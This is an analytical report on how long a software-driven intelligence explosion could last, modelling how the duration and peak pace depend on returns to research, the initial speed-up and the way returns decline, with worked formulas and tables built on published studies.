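# How long a software-driven intelligence explosion could last under different returns to research

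## What is being estimated, and what "how long" can mean

A software-driven intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays roughly constant. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at every such activity could design still better machines. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and researchers have recently used models of economic growth to estimate what would happen if AI took over the rest of the research as well.

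### The feedback loop

Suppose AI systems can do all the work of improving AI software. A company then runs many copies of its best model as researchers, on chips it already owns. The copies find an improvement, say a way to run the same model with half the computation. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, and this larger workforce looks for the next improvement.

The AI workforce would be large from the start compared with the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

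AI could also help design better chips, and companies can buy more of them. Analysts leave this out mainly because improved software can be used in AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Holding the chips fixed therefore isolates the part of the loop that could run in months. It is also a conservative assumption, since developers would probably keep adding chips during an explosion, which would make progress faster than software alone could.

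"Software" here has the broad meaning used in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. It includes basically everything other than the hardware: the structure of a model, the algorithm that trains it, the training data, later fine-tuning, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary code that lets a model use tools or work with other models. Some software improvements make existing abilities cheaper, while others strengthen those abilities or add new ones.

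Analysts track all this with one number, the software level S, which is how much useful AI research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. If an improvement lets the chips run twice as many equally good researchers, S doubles. If it instead makes each researcher more capable, S doubles when the gain is worth as much to research as doubling the number of parallel copies.

That conversion is the weakest part of the definition. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how best to weigh efficiency against capability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to using a common scale at all, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one outstanding researcher. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that a model tracking only efficiency describes a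 "labour explosion" and reveals little about how intelligent the AI becomes. Ord still regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on intelligence whenever that was more productive. A thousandfold rise in S therefore means research capacity equivalent to having a thousand times as many copies, not an AI that is a thousand times more intelligent.

### More researchers, harder research

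Each improvement in this loop enlarges the research workforce, but the next one takes more work because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

Forethought illustrates the contest with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up even though improvements have still become harder to find. The pace stays steady at two months per doubling if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before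 it.

The returns to research, r, measure this balance as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done in the field so far, not just this year's. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) uses the example of doubling the number of researchers. If software efficiency also doubles, r is 1. If it quadruples, which is two doublings, r is 2. If it rises by only about 41%, which is half a doubling, r is 0.5. The toy example that slows down has an r of about 0.6, and the one that speeds up has an r of about 1.7.

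Once AI does the research, progress accelerates only while r is above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest growth equation, in which r is λ (lambda) divided by β (beta). λ is how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research effort at one time, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1, because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. The value of r at the moment of full automation, called the initial returns or r0, therefore determines whether acceleration begins, but how long it continues depends on how r falls afterwards. Chan and colleagues also list other frictions that could end it early: a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs.

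### The starting point, the ceiling and the units

Measuring a duration requires a starting point, and "full automation of AI research" is a vague one. It could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study that simulates the explosion, defines it as having 30 AI copies for every human researcher at an AI company, each as capable as that human and thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. Tadepalli's model has no such starting point, because the share of research tasks that only humans can do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. What matters in that model is how quickly the share shrinks.

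Nine hundred times the labour would not make progress 900 times faster, because the copies would duplicate some of each other's work and share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress accelerates when AI research is first fully automated, before any feedback. The simulation study's central guess is eight, and its authors call the uncertainty massive. Partial automation adds to the uncertainty. If weaker systems have already sped up research for some years, part of the speed-up will have happened before full automation, and some of the easiest improvements will already have been made.

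The other end is the effective limits, the level of software beyond which no further gain is possible on given hardware. Such a level must exist, since no program could make a pocket calculator perform like a top human expert. Ord distinguishes several possible ceilings: the best that any algorithm could achieve, the best that neural networks could achieve, and the lack of training data in some fields. Progress might also stall below all of these because of some weakness in the AI that started the explosion.

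The possible gains are large enough that researchers count them in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a software explosion beginning with a model called GPT-6 could produce a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is five OOMs, and that diminishing returns could set in before efficiency reaches its absolute ceiling.

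OOMs often refer to effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new method halves the computation a training run needs, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the recent growth of effective compute for training at about tenfold a year, so one OOM corresponds to roughly one year of progress at that rate. But an OOM of training efficiency is a different amount of progress from an OOM of the software level S. The simulation study puts the recent doubling time at about six months for training efficiency and about three months for S, on the grounds that more efficient training also yields more capable models. At those rates, a tenfold gain in training efficiency corresponds to about a hundredfold gain in S, so two estimates in OOMs are directly comparable only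 if they measure the same quantity.

### Four meanings of "how long"

Estimates of how long an intelligence explosion would last sometimes measure different things. Forethought's review of earlier work includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2013 expected an explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds", and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who in 2025 doubted that one would last for more than a single order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. These two statements could both be true, because Yudkowsky's is about calendar time and Erdil and Barnett's is about the amount of improvement.

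In its narrowest sense, "how long" means the calendar time during which progress keeps accelerating. In the simple picture, this period ends when r falls to 1. Progress is fastest at that moment, so an explosion that has "ended" in this sense may still be producing improvements at an unprecedented rate.

A broader meaning is the calendar time during which progress stays faster than it was before automation. This includes the slowdown after the peak, and it can be long even without any acceleration. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when automation arrives. Each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress never accelerates after the initial jump, so the narrow duration is zero. But if software doubled every three months before automation, progress stays faster than that for about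 200 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

The result depends on what "the old pace" includes. Before automation, progress came from both software and additional chips, and the simulation study attributes about half to each. That combined pace was twice as fast as software progress alone, and the same example stays ahead of it for only about 50 days.

Ord describes another way the two periods can differ in length. The generation time, which is how long one full round of AI improving AI takes, probably has a minimum, because some steps can only be sped up so far. Once rounds stop getting shorter, progress could continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate until it nears a ceiling. Extraordinary progress would then last long after the acceleration ended.

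"How long" can also mean the time until software reaches its effective limits. This is normally later than the end of acceleration, since returns can fall below 1 while much improvement remains. A curve that flattens out under a ceiling approaches it without ever touching it, so a date for "reaching the limits" means little without a tolerance, such as within a factor of two.

Finally, "how long" can refer to an amount of progress rather than a length of time. Researchers state it in OOMs or in years of progress at the old rate. Years of progress are easier to picture, but using them requires knowing how much of past progress came from software. If half did, software alone must advance at six times its old pace to deliver three years of overall progress in one year. The amount also depends on whether counting stops at the peak, at the limits or at the end of a fixed period.

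These measures can move in opposite directions. In the simulation study, doubling the initial speed-up makes the whole explosion run twice as fast, which halves both the period of acceleration and the time software takes to get near its limits. The total improvement is unchanged. But the time spent above the old pace may grow, because progress starts faster and has to slow down more to return to that pace. In the example with r at 0.7, shortening the first doubling from a month to 15 days lengthens the time above the old pace from about 200 days to about 250.

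Higher initial returns have a similarly mixed effect. Software improves more before r drops below 1, so the acceleration covers more OOMs. But software also improves faster, so returns decline sooner in calendar time. An explosion with high returns can therefore end in fewer months than one with lower returns and still produce far more progress. Ord makes the related point that a model of explosive growth may fit for only a short time and yet fit over a very large range of capabilities.

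Published definitions mix these meanings too. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as years of advances compressed into months or less, which combines an amount of progress with a period of time, and they say that a precise way to identify one has yet to be worked out. The simulation study likewise estimates how many years of progress would fit into one year or into four months. Tadepalli instead requires self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and fixed human labour, to exclude a temporary rise. The example with r at 0.7 fails that test, however fast its first year is. But the test concerns what happens as the technology level grows without bound, and real software has a ceiling, so passing it shows that progress would accelerate but not for how long.

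## How long it lasts if returns stay constant

The simplest way to calculate a duration from returns is to assume that r stays constant. Real returns cannot stay constant forever, but the assumption gives exact formulas, which also work one doubling at a time in a model with falling returns.

### The growth law

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to fit the equation to data, notes that Jones wrote it for the productivity of a whole economy and that later researchers applied it to single technologies such as computer hardware, agriculture and medicine. For AI software it reads:

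growth rate of S = θ × E^λ × S^(−β)

S is the software level, E is the research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale. The growth rate is a fraction of the current software level, so software that improves by 10% a month has a growth rate of 0.1 per month.

The term E^λ describes how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. With λ at 0.6, the value in Forethought's simulation study, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they partly duplicate each other's work. Progress also gets harder as software improves, which is captured by the term S^(−β). With β at 0.25, each doubling of software slows a workforce of a given size by about 16%.

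The ratio of these exponents, λ/β, equals r. Suppose that research effort doubles at regular intervals, as it might in a growing field of human researchers. Each doubling of effort multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^λ, and each doubling of software divides it by 2^β. These effects cancel, and growth stays steady, when software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. Cumulative effort then doubles as often as current effort, so software also doubles λ/β times for every doubling of cumulative effort, which is the definition of r.

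In a human field, effort grows for outside reasons, such as larger budgets. After full automation, effort is the labour that the AI researchers supply. On a fixed stock of chips this labour is proportional to S, so E can be replaced by a constant times S:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Better software raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1) and lowers it if λ is smaller.

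Chan and colleagues derive the same equation in two ways. If software progress only reduces the compute needed to run models, the number of AI researchers grows in exact proportion to efficiency. If it reduces the compute needed to train models, and companies use the savings to train more capable ones, the proportionality is an extra assumption, which Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". Defining S as research labour makes the equation true by definition, but then the difficulty is measuring S.

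### The length of each doubling

This version of the law leaves out the computing power that experiments use. In Forethought's simulation study, research needs both labour and compute, and the relative importance of labour, α, is set at 0.5. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, where p = λα is the parallel-labour exponent. With λ at 0.6, p is 0.3, so twice as many researchers make progress only about 23% faster. Fixed compute also lowers r from λ/β to p/β, which is 1.2 when β is 0.25.

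A doubling of software now has two effects on the growth rate. The larger workforce multiplies it by 2^p, and the greater difficulty of further improvements divides it by 2^β. Since β equals p/r, the combined effect is to multiply the growth rate by 2^(p(1−1/r)). Faster growth means shorter doublings, so:

length of the next doubling = length of this doubling × 2^(−p(1−1/r))

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and software grows exponentially. When r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant proportion.

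That proportion can be small. Forethought calculates that with r at 2.5 and p at 0.3, software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles once. With r at 1.2, it must double 20 times.

### Adding up the doublings

Ord recounts an example that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Digital researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, so they then work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total time never exceeds four years.

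The same thing happens whenever each doubling takes a constant fraction q of the time of the one before. The lengths form a geometric series, and their sum is finite:

time to blow-up = length of the first doubling ÷ (1 − q), where q = 2^(−p(1−1/r))

The blow-up is the moment when the equation gives infinite software. In the accelerating version of Forethought's toy example about AI researchers writing papers, the first doubling takes two months and q is 0.75, so the blow-up comes after eight months.

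Forethought's simulation study uses more realistic inputs, with p at 0.3 and software doubling every three months before automation. An eightfold initial speed-up makes the first doubling take 0.375 months, or about 11 days. The figures below are this report's own calculations from these inputs, not results from the study. A millionfold gain takes 20 doublings, which would have taken five years at the pace before automation.

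| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a millionfold gain in S | Time to blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 115% | 38 months | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | 7.5 months | never |
| 1.2 | 97% | 5.5 months | 11 months |
| 2.4 | 89% | 3.0 months | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 86% | 2.6 months | 2.7 months |

Raising r from 1.2 to 2.4 brings the blow-up forward by almost eight months, but raising it again to 3.6 brings it forward by only about 18 more days. Even if improvements never got harder to find, which would make r infinite, the blow-up would still take two months, because the AI researchers would duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips for experiments.

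Growth is steadily exponential when r is 1 and blows up when r is above 1, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first few months. A millionfold gain takes 7.5 months with r at 1 and 5.5 months with r at 1.2.

At r = 0.6, progress keeps slowing after the initial jump. Each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and after 15 doublings the pace is back to the old software rate of one every three months. Those 15 doublings take about 18 months, compared with 45 months at the old rate. Software progress therefore stays above its old pace for longer than the r = 1.2 case takes to blow up. It stays above the old combined pace of software and hardware for only about seven and a half months.

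When r is above 1, the time left until the blow-up is a fixed multiple of the current doubling time, about 29 at r = 1.2. The pace has therefore doubled when half the time to the blow-up has passed, and risen tenfold when nine-tenths has passed. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, where the assumption of constant returns is least believable.

### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues apply the simpler version of the law, without a limit on experiments, to estimates from three subfields of AI research. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which gives an r of about 1.39. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

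For the pace of software progress to rise tenfold, software must double about 8.5 times, or nine after rounding up. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a figure based on a recent estimate of how quickly training efficiency improves, all nine take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, continue the same series to its end and get 19.0 months. The blow-up would come less than two months after the pace reaches tenfold.

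The date also depends on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the blow-up comes at 19.0 months. If 4.5 months is instead the doubling time implied by the growth rate on the first day, progress speeds up during the first doubling, which then takes only 3.9 months, and the blow-up comes at 16.7 months.

In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random times, at an average rate that rises with the software level, so the model gives a range of blow-up dates instead of a single one. The condition for a blow-up is still that r exceeds 1. If each improvement doubles the software level, the average time to blow-up is again 19 months, and the middle 90% of outcomes runs from about 10 to 32 months. The range is narrower if progress consists of many small improvements, because short and long delays average out. Li and colleagues present such figures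 as illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

The starting pace matters even more. Chan and colleagues start from today's rate of improvement and assume it doesn't jump when AI takes over the research. If it jumped eightfold, as in the worked example, and λ and β stayed the same, this report calculates that the blow-up would come after about 2.4 months instead of 19.

### Why r alone does not set the duration

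Chan and colleagues' r of 1.39 is not much higher than the 1.2 in the worked example, yet each doubling of software raises the pace by 31% in their calculation and by only 3.5% in the example. Most of the gap comes from the sizes of λ and β, the exponents whose ratio is r. That ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between the exponents determines how quickly. Exponents of 1.40 and 1.01 have about the same ratio as exponents of 0.30 and 0.22, but their difference is almost five times as large.

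The next table varies the parallel-labour exponent and adjusts β to keep r at 1.39. The first doubling stays at 4.5 months. The top row restates Chan and colleagues' result, and the other rows are original calculations.

| p | What the value assumes | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | Extra researchers make each other more productive | 8.5 | 17 months |
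| 1.0 | No duplication and no limit from compute | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.6 | Some duplication, no limit from compute | 20 | 37 months |
| 0.3 | Some duplication and fixed compute for experiments | 40 | 72 months |

With the same returns, progress could therefore become ten times as fast after a year and a half or after six years. Software has to improve a few hundredfold (nine doublings) in the fast case and about a trillionfold (40 doublings) in the slow one, so the slow case requires a much stronger assumption about how long returns stay constant.

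The top row is hard to defend as a description of research, because a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill, who produced the underlying estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say the available data can't be used to estimate the separate exponents well, but hope the estimates of overall returns are more reliable. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1.

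A history of steady growth mainly shows the ratio. If research effort grew by 20% a year and software by 28%, r would be 1.4, whether the exponents behind it were large or small. Two fields with identical records under human researchers could therefore accelerate at very different speeds once AI did the work. Chan and colleagues' 17 months is thus better read as the fast end of the range for an r of 1.39, at least without an initial speed-up. An eightfold speed-up would shorten the time in the bottom row from six years to nine months.

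The toy example comes from Forethought's earlier report, which leaves out duplication and limits on compute. This amounts to setting p to 1. In one of the report's illustrations, r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If p were 0.3, they would take about 26, 23, 20 and 17 days.

A low exponent p delays a dramatic acceleration, but when returns are too low for any acceleration, it also makes the fast progress after automation last longer. In the earlier example with r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and progress stays ahead of the old pace for about 200 days. With p at 0.3, each doubling would take only 9% longer, and progress would stay ahead for nearly two years.

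### What the infinite endpoint means

If r stays above 1, software in the model becomes infinitely good on a particular date. Chan and colleagues treat this as a point where the model breaks down, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ord adds that infinitely good software would require infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time.

Li and colleagues mention an earlier curve of this kind, which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but a month before that date the actual population was far below it.

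The worked example also runs into trouble well before the blow-up, because it requires returns to stay constant while S grows by many orders of magnitude. With r at 1.2, S has already grown by 20 orders of magnitude after 9.9 months, when the pace is ten times its initial value. About three days before the blow-up, S has grown by 40 orders of magnitude and doubles in less than three hours.

Li and colleagues prove that the equation no longer blows up if the rate of improvement levels off at some maximum, however high. They conclude that the singularity is a property of the idealised equation. The blow-up date therefore implies only that returns must stop being constant before then. The equation does not indicate whether this would happen in the first month or after most of the possible improvement.

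The formula still gives a minimum time if returns only fall from their starting value and the other inputs stay the same, because software then reaches every level later than it would with constant returns. In the worked example with r starting at 1.2, a millionfold gain would take at least five and a half months.

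## How long it lasts if returns fall: linear, late and early declines

The simplest rule for how returns might fall comes from Forethought's simulation study, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Under their rule, r drops by the same amount every time software doubles and reaches zero at the effective limits. The study does not report the formulas, durations and tables below, which were calculated for this report from its equations.

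### A fixed loss with every doubling

Suppose the effective limits are N doublings of software away when AI takes over the research. Each doubling then takes r0/N off the returns, so after n doublings:

r = r0 × (1 − n/N)

The rule measures distance to the limits in doublings, so the scale is logarithmic. If the limits are 11 OOMs away, software is halfway there after 5.5 OOMs, and r has halved. At that point, software could still become about 300,000 times more efficient.

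Forethought's Davidson has described the model as four lines of code. The first doubles the software level. The second adds the time that doubling took to the total elapsed time. The third multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r−1)), the same factor as under constant returns, to get the next doubling time. The fourth subtracts r0/N from r. The program then repeats these steps.

The parallel-labour exponent p stays fixed and r equals p/β, so r falls only because β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, rises. Extra AI researchers still speed up the work as much as before, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find by a larger factor. With p at 0.3, β is 0.25 when r is 1.2, 0.3 when r is 1 and 0.6 when r is 0.5, and it grows without bound as r approaches zero.

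### Where the acceleration ends

Let x be the fraction of the logarithmic distance that software has covered, so that x = n/N. Progress accelerates until r0(1 − x) = 1, which gives:

x = 1 − 1/r0

When r0 is 1.2, r reaches 1 after falling by a sixth, so the acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the limits. The next table converts this fraction into OOMs of effective training compute for the study's lowest, middle and highest distances to the limits. Each OOM is worth about a year of AI progress at the recent overall rate.

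| r0 | Share of the distance covered when acceleration ends | Limits 6 OOMs away | Limits 11 OOMs away | Limits 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4 | 58% | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| 3.6 | 72% | 4.3 | 7.9 | 11.6 |

The top row uses the study's middle estimate of r0 and its nearest limits, and the result, a single OOM, is in line with Erdil and Barnett's sceptical view.

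Doubling r0 from 1.2 to 2.4 makes the accelerating stretch 3.5 times as long, while moving the limits from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude makes it 2.7 times as long. Raising r0 further, from 2.4 to 3.6, lengthens the stretch by only about a quarter, because the acceleration already covers most of the distance to the limits.

Neither p nor the initial speed-up appears in the formula. They affect how quickly software reaches the turning point, but not how much it has improved by then.

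### How fast progress becomes at the peak

As under constant returns, each doubling of software doubles the pace of progress p(1 − 1/r) times. Adding up these contributions from the start to the turning point gives the total number of times the pace doubles. When N is large, an integral is a good approximation to the sum:

pN × ∫ [1 − 1/(r0(1 − x))] dx, from x = 0 to x = 1 − 1/r0

The first term contributes 1 − 1/r0 and the second contributes −(ln r0)/r0. The peak pace is therefore:

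peak pace ÷ initial pace = 2^(pN[1 − (1 + ln r0)/r0])

Before automation, S doubles four times a year and accounts for half of AI progress, so a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of S. Forethought's middle estimate puts the limits 11 years of progress away, so N is 88. The times in the table come from running the model one doubling at a time with this N, p at 0.3 and an eightfold initial speed-up.

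| r0 | Doublings until the peak | Peak pace relative to the start | Time until the peak | Shortest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15 | 1.3 times | 4.7 months | 9 days |
| 2.4 | 51 | 55 times | 3.6 months | 5 hours |
| 3.6 | 64 | about 800 times | 2.8 months | 20 minutes |

With r0 at 2.4, software goes through more than three times as many doublings before the peak as it does with r0 at 1.2, but reaches the peak about a month earlier. With r0 at 2.4, the first 20 doublings take 3.1 months. By then each doubling takes little more than a day, and the remaining 31 or so take about two weeks in total. With r0 at 1.2, every doubling before the peak takes between 9 and 11 days.

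The duration of the acceleration at first rises with r0, because there are hardly any accelerating doublings when r0 is barely above 1. With these inputs, it peaks at just under six months when r0 is about 1.4 and then declines. With an initial speed-up of four instead of eight, the longest acceleration would last almost a year.

In the 1.2 case, almost all the extra progress in the first 12 months comes from the eightfold speed-up at the start. Progress peaks at 1.3 times its pace just after that speed-up, then slows down. Software doubles about 35 times over the 12 months, which is worth 4.4 years of AI progress at the old overall rate. If r stayed at exactly 1, so that progress never accelerated after the initial jump, the figure would be 4.0 years.

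### What the other inputs change

With r0 at 1.2, the acceleration lasts 2.7 months if the limits are 6 years of progress away and a little over six months if they are 16 years away. With r0 at 2.4, it lasts about three and a half months at either distance, because the early doublings, when r has hardly fallen, take up most of that time. The peak pace still differs greatly, at about 9 times the initial pace with the nearer limits and about 340 times with the farther ones.

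The peak is also very sensitive to p because p multiplies the whole exponent. Doubling p to 0.6 squares the rise, from 55-fold to about 3,000-fold. Halving p to 0.15 reduces the rise to about sevenfold.

The results also depend on how training efficiency is converted into doublings of S. Converting 11 OOMs of training efficiency directly, at two doublings of S for each doubling of training efficiency, gives 73 doublings instead of 88. The totals differ because the study rounds its rates of progress. A tenfold gain per year is about 3.3 doublings of effective compute, but the study's doubling times imply four. With 73 doublings, the peak for an r0 of 2.4 is about 28 times the initial pace, half the figure in the table. The acceleration lasts about as long as before in that case, and about four months when r0 is 1.2.

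The shortest doubling times in the table are hard to take literally, because 20 minutes would leave no time to train a new AI system. The mathematical model therefore probably stops being accurate well before r falls to 1. The acceleration would then end earlier, or at a lower peak, than the returns alone imply.

With constant returns, Chan and colleagues forecast a tenfold pace after about 17 months. If r instead falls linearly from their starting value of 1.39 towards limits 11 OOMs away, with their other inputs unchanged, the acceleration ends after about 20 months and 3 OOMs, with progress about five times as fast as at the start. The pace would reach tenfold only if the limits were about 16 OOMs away, the top of Forethought's range. Because 1.39 is close to 1, even a gentle decline in r prevents most of the acceleration that constant returns would produce.

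### The slow tail

Progress is fastest when r falls to 1, and it slows only gradually at first. With r0 at 1.2, the pace returns to its initial level, still eight times the old pace of software progress, after about nine months. It falls to the old combined pace of software and hardware after about 21 months, and to the old pace of software alone after about 28 months. The period of unusually fast progress is therefore several times as long as the period of acceleration.

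Higher returns shorten this period too. With r0 at 2.4, progress falls back to its initial pace after about four and a half months, to the old combined pace after about six, and to the old software pace after eight or nine. By then software has made about ten years' worth of progress and has little room left to improve. With r0 at 1.2, software has made about six years' worth of progress when it falls back to the old software pace, and nearly half the distance to the limits remains.

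Most of that remaining distance is out of reach in practice. With r0 at 1.2, each doubling takes more than a year once software has covered 62% of the distance. At 75%, a doubling takes about 50 years, and at 90% it takes millions of years. Doublings slow this much because β grows without bound as r approaches zero, so a fixed stock of chips can't supply enough labour to keep up. If initial returns are low, software could effectively stall several OOMs below its limits. With r0 at 2.4, each doubling takes less than a year until software has covered 93% of the distance.

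### Late and early declines

Forethought says its assumption of a linear fall could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay near their initial value until software is within an order of magnitude of its limits. They might instead fall much earlier, perhaps because further progress would require huge experiments that a fixed stock of chips cannot run. In a later discussion, Forethought's Davidson thought there was a good chance that r would fall below 1 at some point during ten orders of magnitude of progress, even if it started above 1.

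One extra parameter is enough to compare these possibilities:

r = r0 × (1 − x^k)

As before, x is the fraction of the logarithmic distance covered. Returns start at r0 and reach zero at the limits for every k, but k determines when most of the fall happens. When k is 1, the formula is the linear rule. When k is 4, r has lost only 6% of its initial value halfway to the limits. When k is 1/2, r has lost 10% after only 1% of the distance and 71% by the halfway point.

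Setting r equal to 1 gives the point where acceleration ends:

x = (1 − 1/r0)^(1/k)

| r0 | Late fall (k = 4) | Linear fall (k = 1) | Early fall (k = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 64% | 17% | 3% |
| 2.4 | 87% | 58% | 34% |
| 3.6 | 92% | 72% | 52% |

With r0 at 1.2 and limits 11 OOMs away, the acceleration could end after 7 OOMs if returns decline late, or after 0.3 OOMs if they decline early. With r0 at 3.6, it would end after 10.1 OOMs with a late decline or 5.7 with an early one.

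The shape of the decline matters most when r0 is near 1, because a small fall in r then ends the acceleration. If r0 is 1.2, r reaches 1 after falling only 17%, and the three shapes reach that point at very different times. If r0 is 3.6, r has to fall 72%. Even with a rapid early decline, that happens only halfway to the limits, and a late decline can't delay it much beyond the linear case because r must still reach zero at the limits.

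Tadepalli's central estimate of efficiency returns is very close to 1, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It covers only how much research a unit of computing power can do on tasks that AI can already perform, so it is not a direct estimate of r0 for S. But if r0 were 1.07, the acceleration would cover about 7% of the distance under a linear decline, 51% under a late decline and less than 0.5% under an early one. When r0 is this close to 1, the shape of the decline matters more than any plausible refinement of r0.

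If returns fall late, the exact value of r0 matters much less than under a linear fall, provided it is above 1. An r0 of 1.05 would keep progress accelerating for 47% of the distance, compared with 64% for an r0 of 1.2. Under a linear fall, the same increase in r0 more than triples the share, from 5% to 17%. A long acceleration therefore requires either high initial returns or initial returns slightly above 1 that fall late.

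The shape of the decline has a different effect on calendar time. The next table again uses 88 doublings to the limits, a p of 0.3 and an eightfold initial speed-up. The last column gives progress as the number of years it would have taken at the old overall rate.

| r0 | Decline | How long progress accelerates | Peak pace relative to the start | Years of progress in the first 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
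| 1.2 | Late | 9.7 months | 5 times | 9.5 |
| 1.2 | Linear | 4.7 months | 1.3 times | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | Early | about 1 month | 1.03 times | 2.8 |
| 2.4 | Late | 3.3 months | about 3,300 times | 11 |
| 2.4 | Linear | 3.6 months | 55 times | 10.3 |
| 2.4 | Early | 4.2 months | 6 times | 7.6 |

With r0 at 1.2, the acceleration lasts about ten times as long under a late fall in returns as under an early one. With r0 at 2.4, the durations differ by less than a month and their order is reversed, with the early fall giving the longest acceleration. Under an early fall, progress speeds up less from one doubling to the next, so software takes longer to reach the turning point even though that point is far fewer doublings away.

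The last column varies less than the peak pace. Under an early fall with r0 at 1.2, progress hardly accelerates, but software still makes 2.8 years' worth of progress in a year because of the initial speed-up. With r0 at 2.4, the peak pace differs 60-fold between the late and linear cases, but this adds less than a year's worth of progress because software is close to its limits by then in both.

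Ord gives an example of an even later fall. Many processes that begin as exponential growth turn out to be the first part of an S-shaped curve, and the standard equation for such a curve is the logistic:

growth rate = constant × (1 − A/K)

A is the current level and K is the ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, one OOM below it, the growth rate is 90% of what it would be without a ceiling, and at a hundredth it is 99%. Ord suggests that explosive growth might likewise follow its original curve closely until it gets near some upper bound. In the family above, r would behave similarly only with a k of about 60, which would make it halve one doubling before the limits. Progress would then keep accelerating for 97% of the distance to the limits, even with an r0 of 1.2.

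The logistic curve is a convenient description of a ceiling, but it is not evidence that research returns behave this way. On this curve, the ceiling has almost no effect until the last OOM. Research could become harder long before that, because researchers can exhaust one kind of improvement after another. The evidence on how returns have fallen in other technologies is more directly relevant.

The assumed shape also affects r0. Forethought first estimates returns of about 1.7, then subtracts 0.5 for the software progress it expects by 2030, before full automation, which gives its middle estimate of 1.2. It calculates the subtraction with the linear rule. If the limits are ten OOMs away, r falls by 0.17 per OOM, or about 0.5 over the three OOMs Forethought allows for.

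If returns fell late, with k at 4 over the same ten OOMs, those three OOMs would reduce r only from 1.7 to 1.69. If they fell early, with k at 1/2, r would be about 0.8 by the time AI took over the research, and progress would never accelerate after the initial jump. The early curve is steepest at its start, so the 0.8 figure depends heavily on when we assume the decline begins. Still, r0 depends on the shape of the decline. A late fall would make initial returns higher and keep them high for longer, whereas an early fall could end the period of acceleration while humans were still doing much of the research.

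## What simulations with uncertain inputs find

The returns to research, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits are all too uncertain to trust a single calculation, so Davidson and Houlden ran their model as a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a random value for every uncertain input, and they treat the share of runs that reach a given result as the probability of that result. In every run, r falls linearly to zero at the effective limits.

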